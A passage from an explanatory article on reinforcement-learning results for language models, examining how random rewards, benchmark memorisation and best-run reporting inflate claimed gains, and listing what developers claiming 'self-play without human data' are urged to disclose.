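The mid-training copy gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the starting model matters. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no recorded score exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned answers from meaningless questions, but the instruction could still prompt it to produce mathematical reasoning, which random rewards sometimes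 reinforced.

The highest scores exaggerate the effect. The 80% result came from one run out of 16, and the mean gain across all 16 was 4.5 points. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Reporting only the best run could therefore make chance look like effective teaching. The gains were more widespread when the mid-training copy learned from its own answers.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Memorisation accounts well for Qwen's results on old benchmarks, while Mao and colleagues show that random rewards can sometimes bring out a more general skill. In both cases the ability came from pretraining. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment consistent with this. With rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. At 50%, where the reward carried no information, it didn't learn.

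These findings don't invalidate every result on Qwen. Absolute Zero's average includes MATH-500, AMC and the 2024 AIME, all of which Qwen2.5-7B seems to have partly memorised. But Absolute Zero also raised the plain model's score by 10.0 points (three problems) on the 2025 AIME, and by 13.2 points on Minerva, where Wu and colleagues found almost no sign of memorisation. The Minerva gain is hard to attribute to recalled test questions, though it could still come from skills the model learned in pretraining. A run with random rewards on the same tasks would help to show how much of the gain does.

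### Making the claim checkable

A developer who reports "self-play without human data" should give readers enough information to test both parts of the claim:

- the stage of training that used no human data, the exact base model, and what is known about its pretraining text;
- the number and origin of all problems, examples and documents, along with the verifiers, prompts and reward formulas that people designed;
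- which role the learner or its copies fill, and whether that role changes during training;
- the base model's score with the prompt and settings that suit it best;
- the average and spread of several runs, as well as the best one;
- the computing power used by every role, and the results of control runs with human-written problems, a frozen proposer and random rewards on the same budget;
- scores on problems that are newer than the base model's data or freshly generated, and results against fixed outside opponents if the system plays games.

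The label matters much less to a reader who has this information. SPICE is self-play with or without its documents and under any of the reward formulas that Liu and colleagues tried, yet its score varied by several points across these versions. The label doesn't help a forecaster predict those differences or work out whether the supply of documents will run short. R1-Zero isn't self-play, but someone who knows its problems, verifier and base model can still judge its results.

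The self-play label is still useful for choosing tests. If a model trains against a changing version of itself, a reader should ask for results against fixed opponents or frozen proposers. If a model practises alone on a fixed set of problems, the number of problems it can still learn from is more important.
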